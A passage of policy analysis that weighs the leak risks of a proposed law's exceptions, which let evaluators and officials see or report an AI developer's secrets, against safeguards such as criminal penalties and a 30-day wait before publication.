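A developer could object that every exception creates another way for its secrets to leak. An evaluator who wanted to expose a training method could claim to believe it was dangerous, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the claim was insincere. Government agencies also lose secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office, including files from security clearance investigations.

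The exceptions limit this risk by matching the information to the recipient. Nobody gets the weights, which are the easiest asset for a thief to use. An official may get the training method, but a US official who leaked it could go to prison under section 1905. If the method is especially valuable, the official could read about it on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. No exception would cover an evaluator who sent the same document to a rival company. Even if a prosecutor could not prove that an evaluator acted dishonestly, the licensing authority could withdraw their status under a lower standard of proof.

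The developer's concern about publication is more convincing. An evaluator may misjudge how much the public needs to know, and the developer cannot undo the mistake. The proposed law would therefore normally require the evaluator to report to the authority and wait 30 days before publishing details. A developer that wanted to avoid publication could use that time to fix the problem or show the authority why the evaluator was wrong.

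Removing the exceptions would not stop all leaks. The claims about Astra's design reached The Information despite OpenAI's policies, and nobody has publicly identified the source. An evaluator with no legal way to report a danger might turn to a journalist, who has no duty to protect the developer's secrets and may not know which details would help an attacker.
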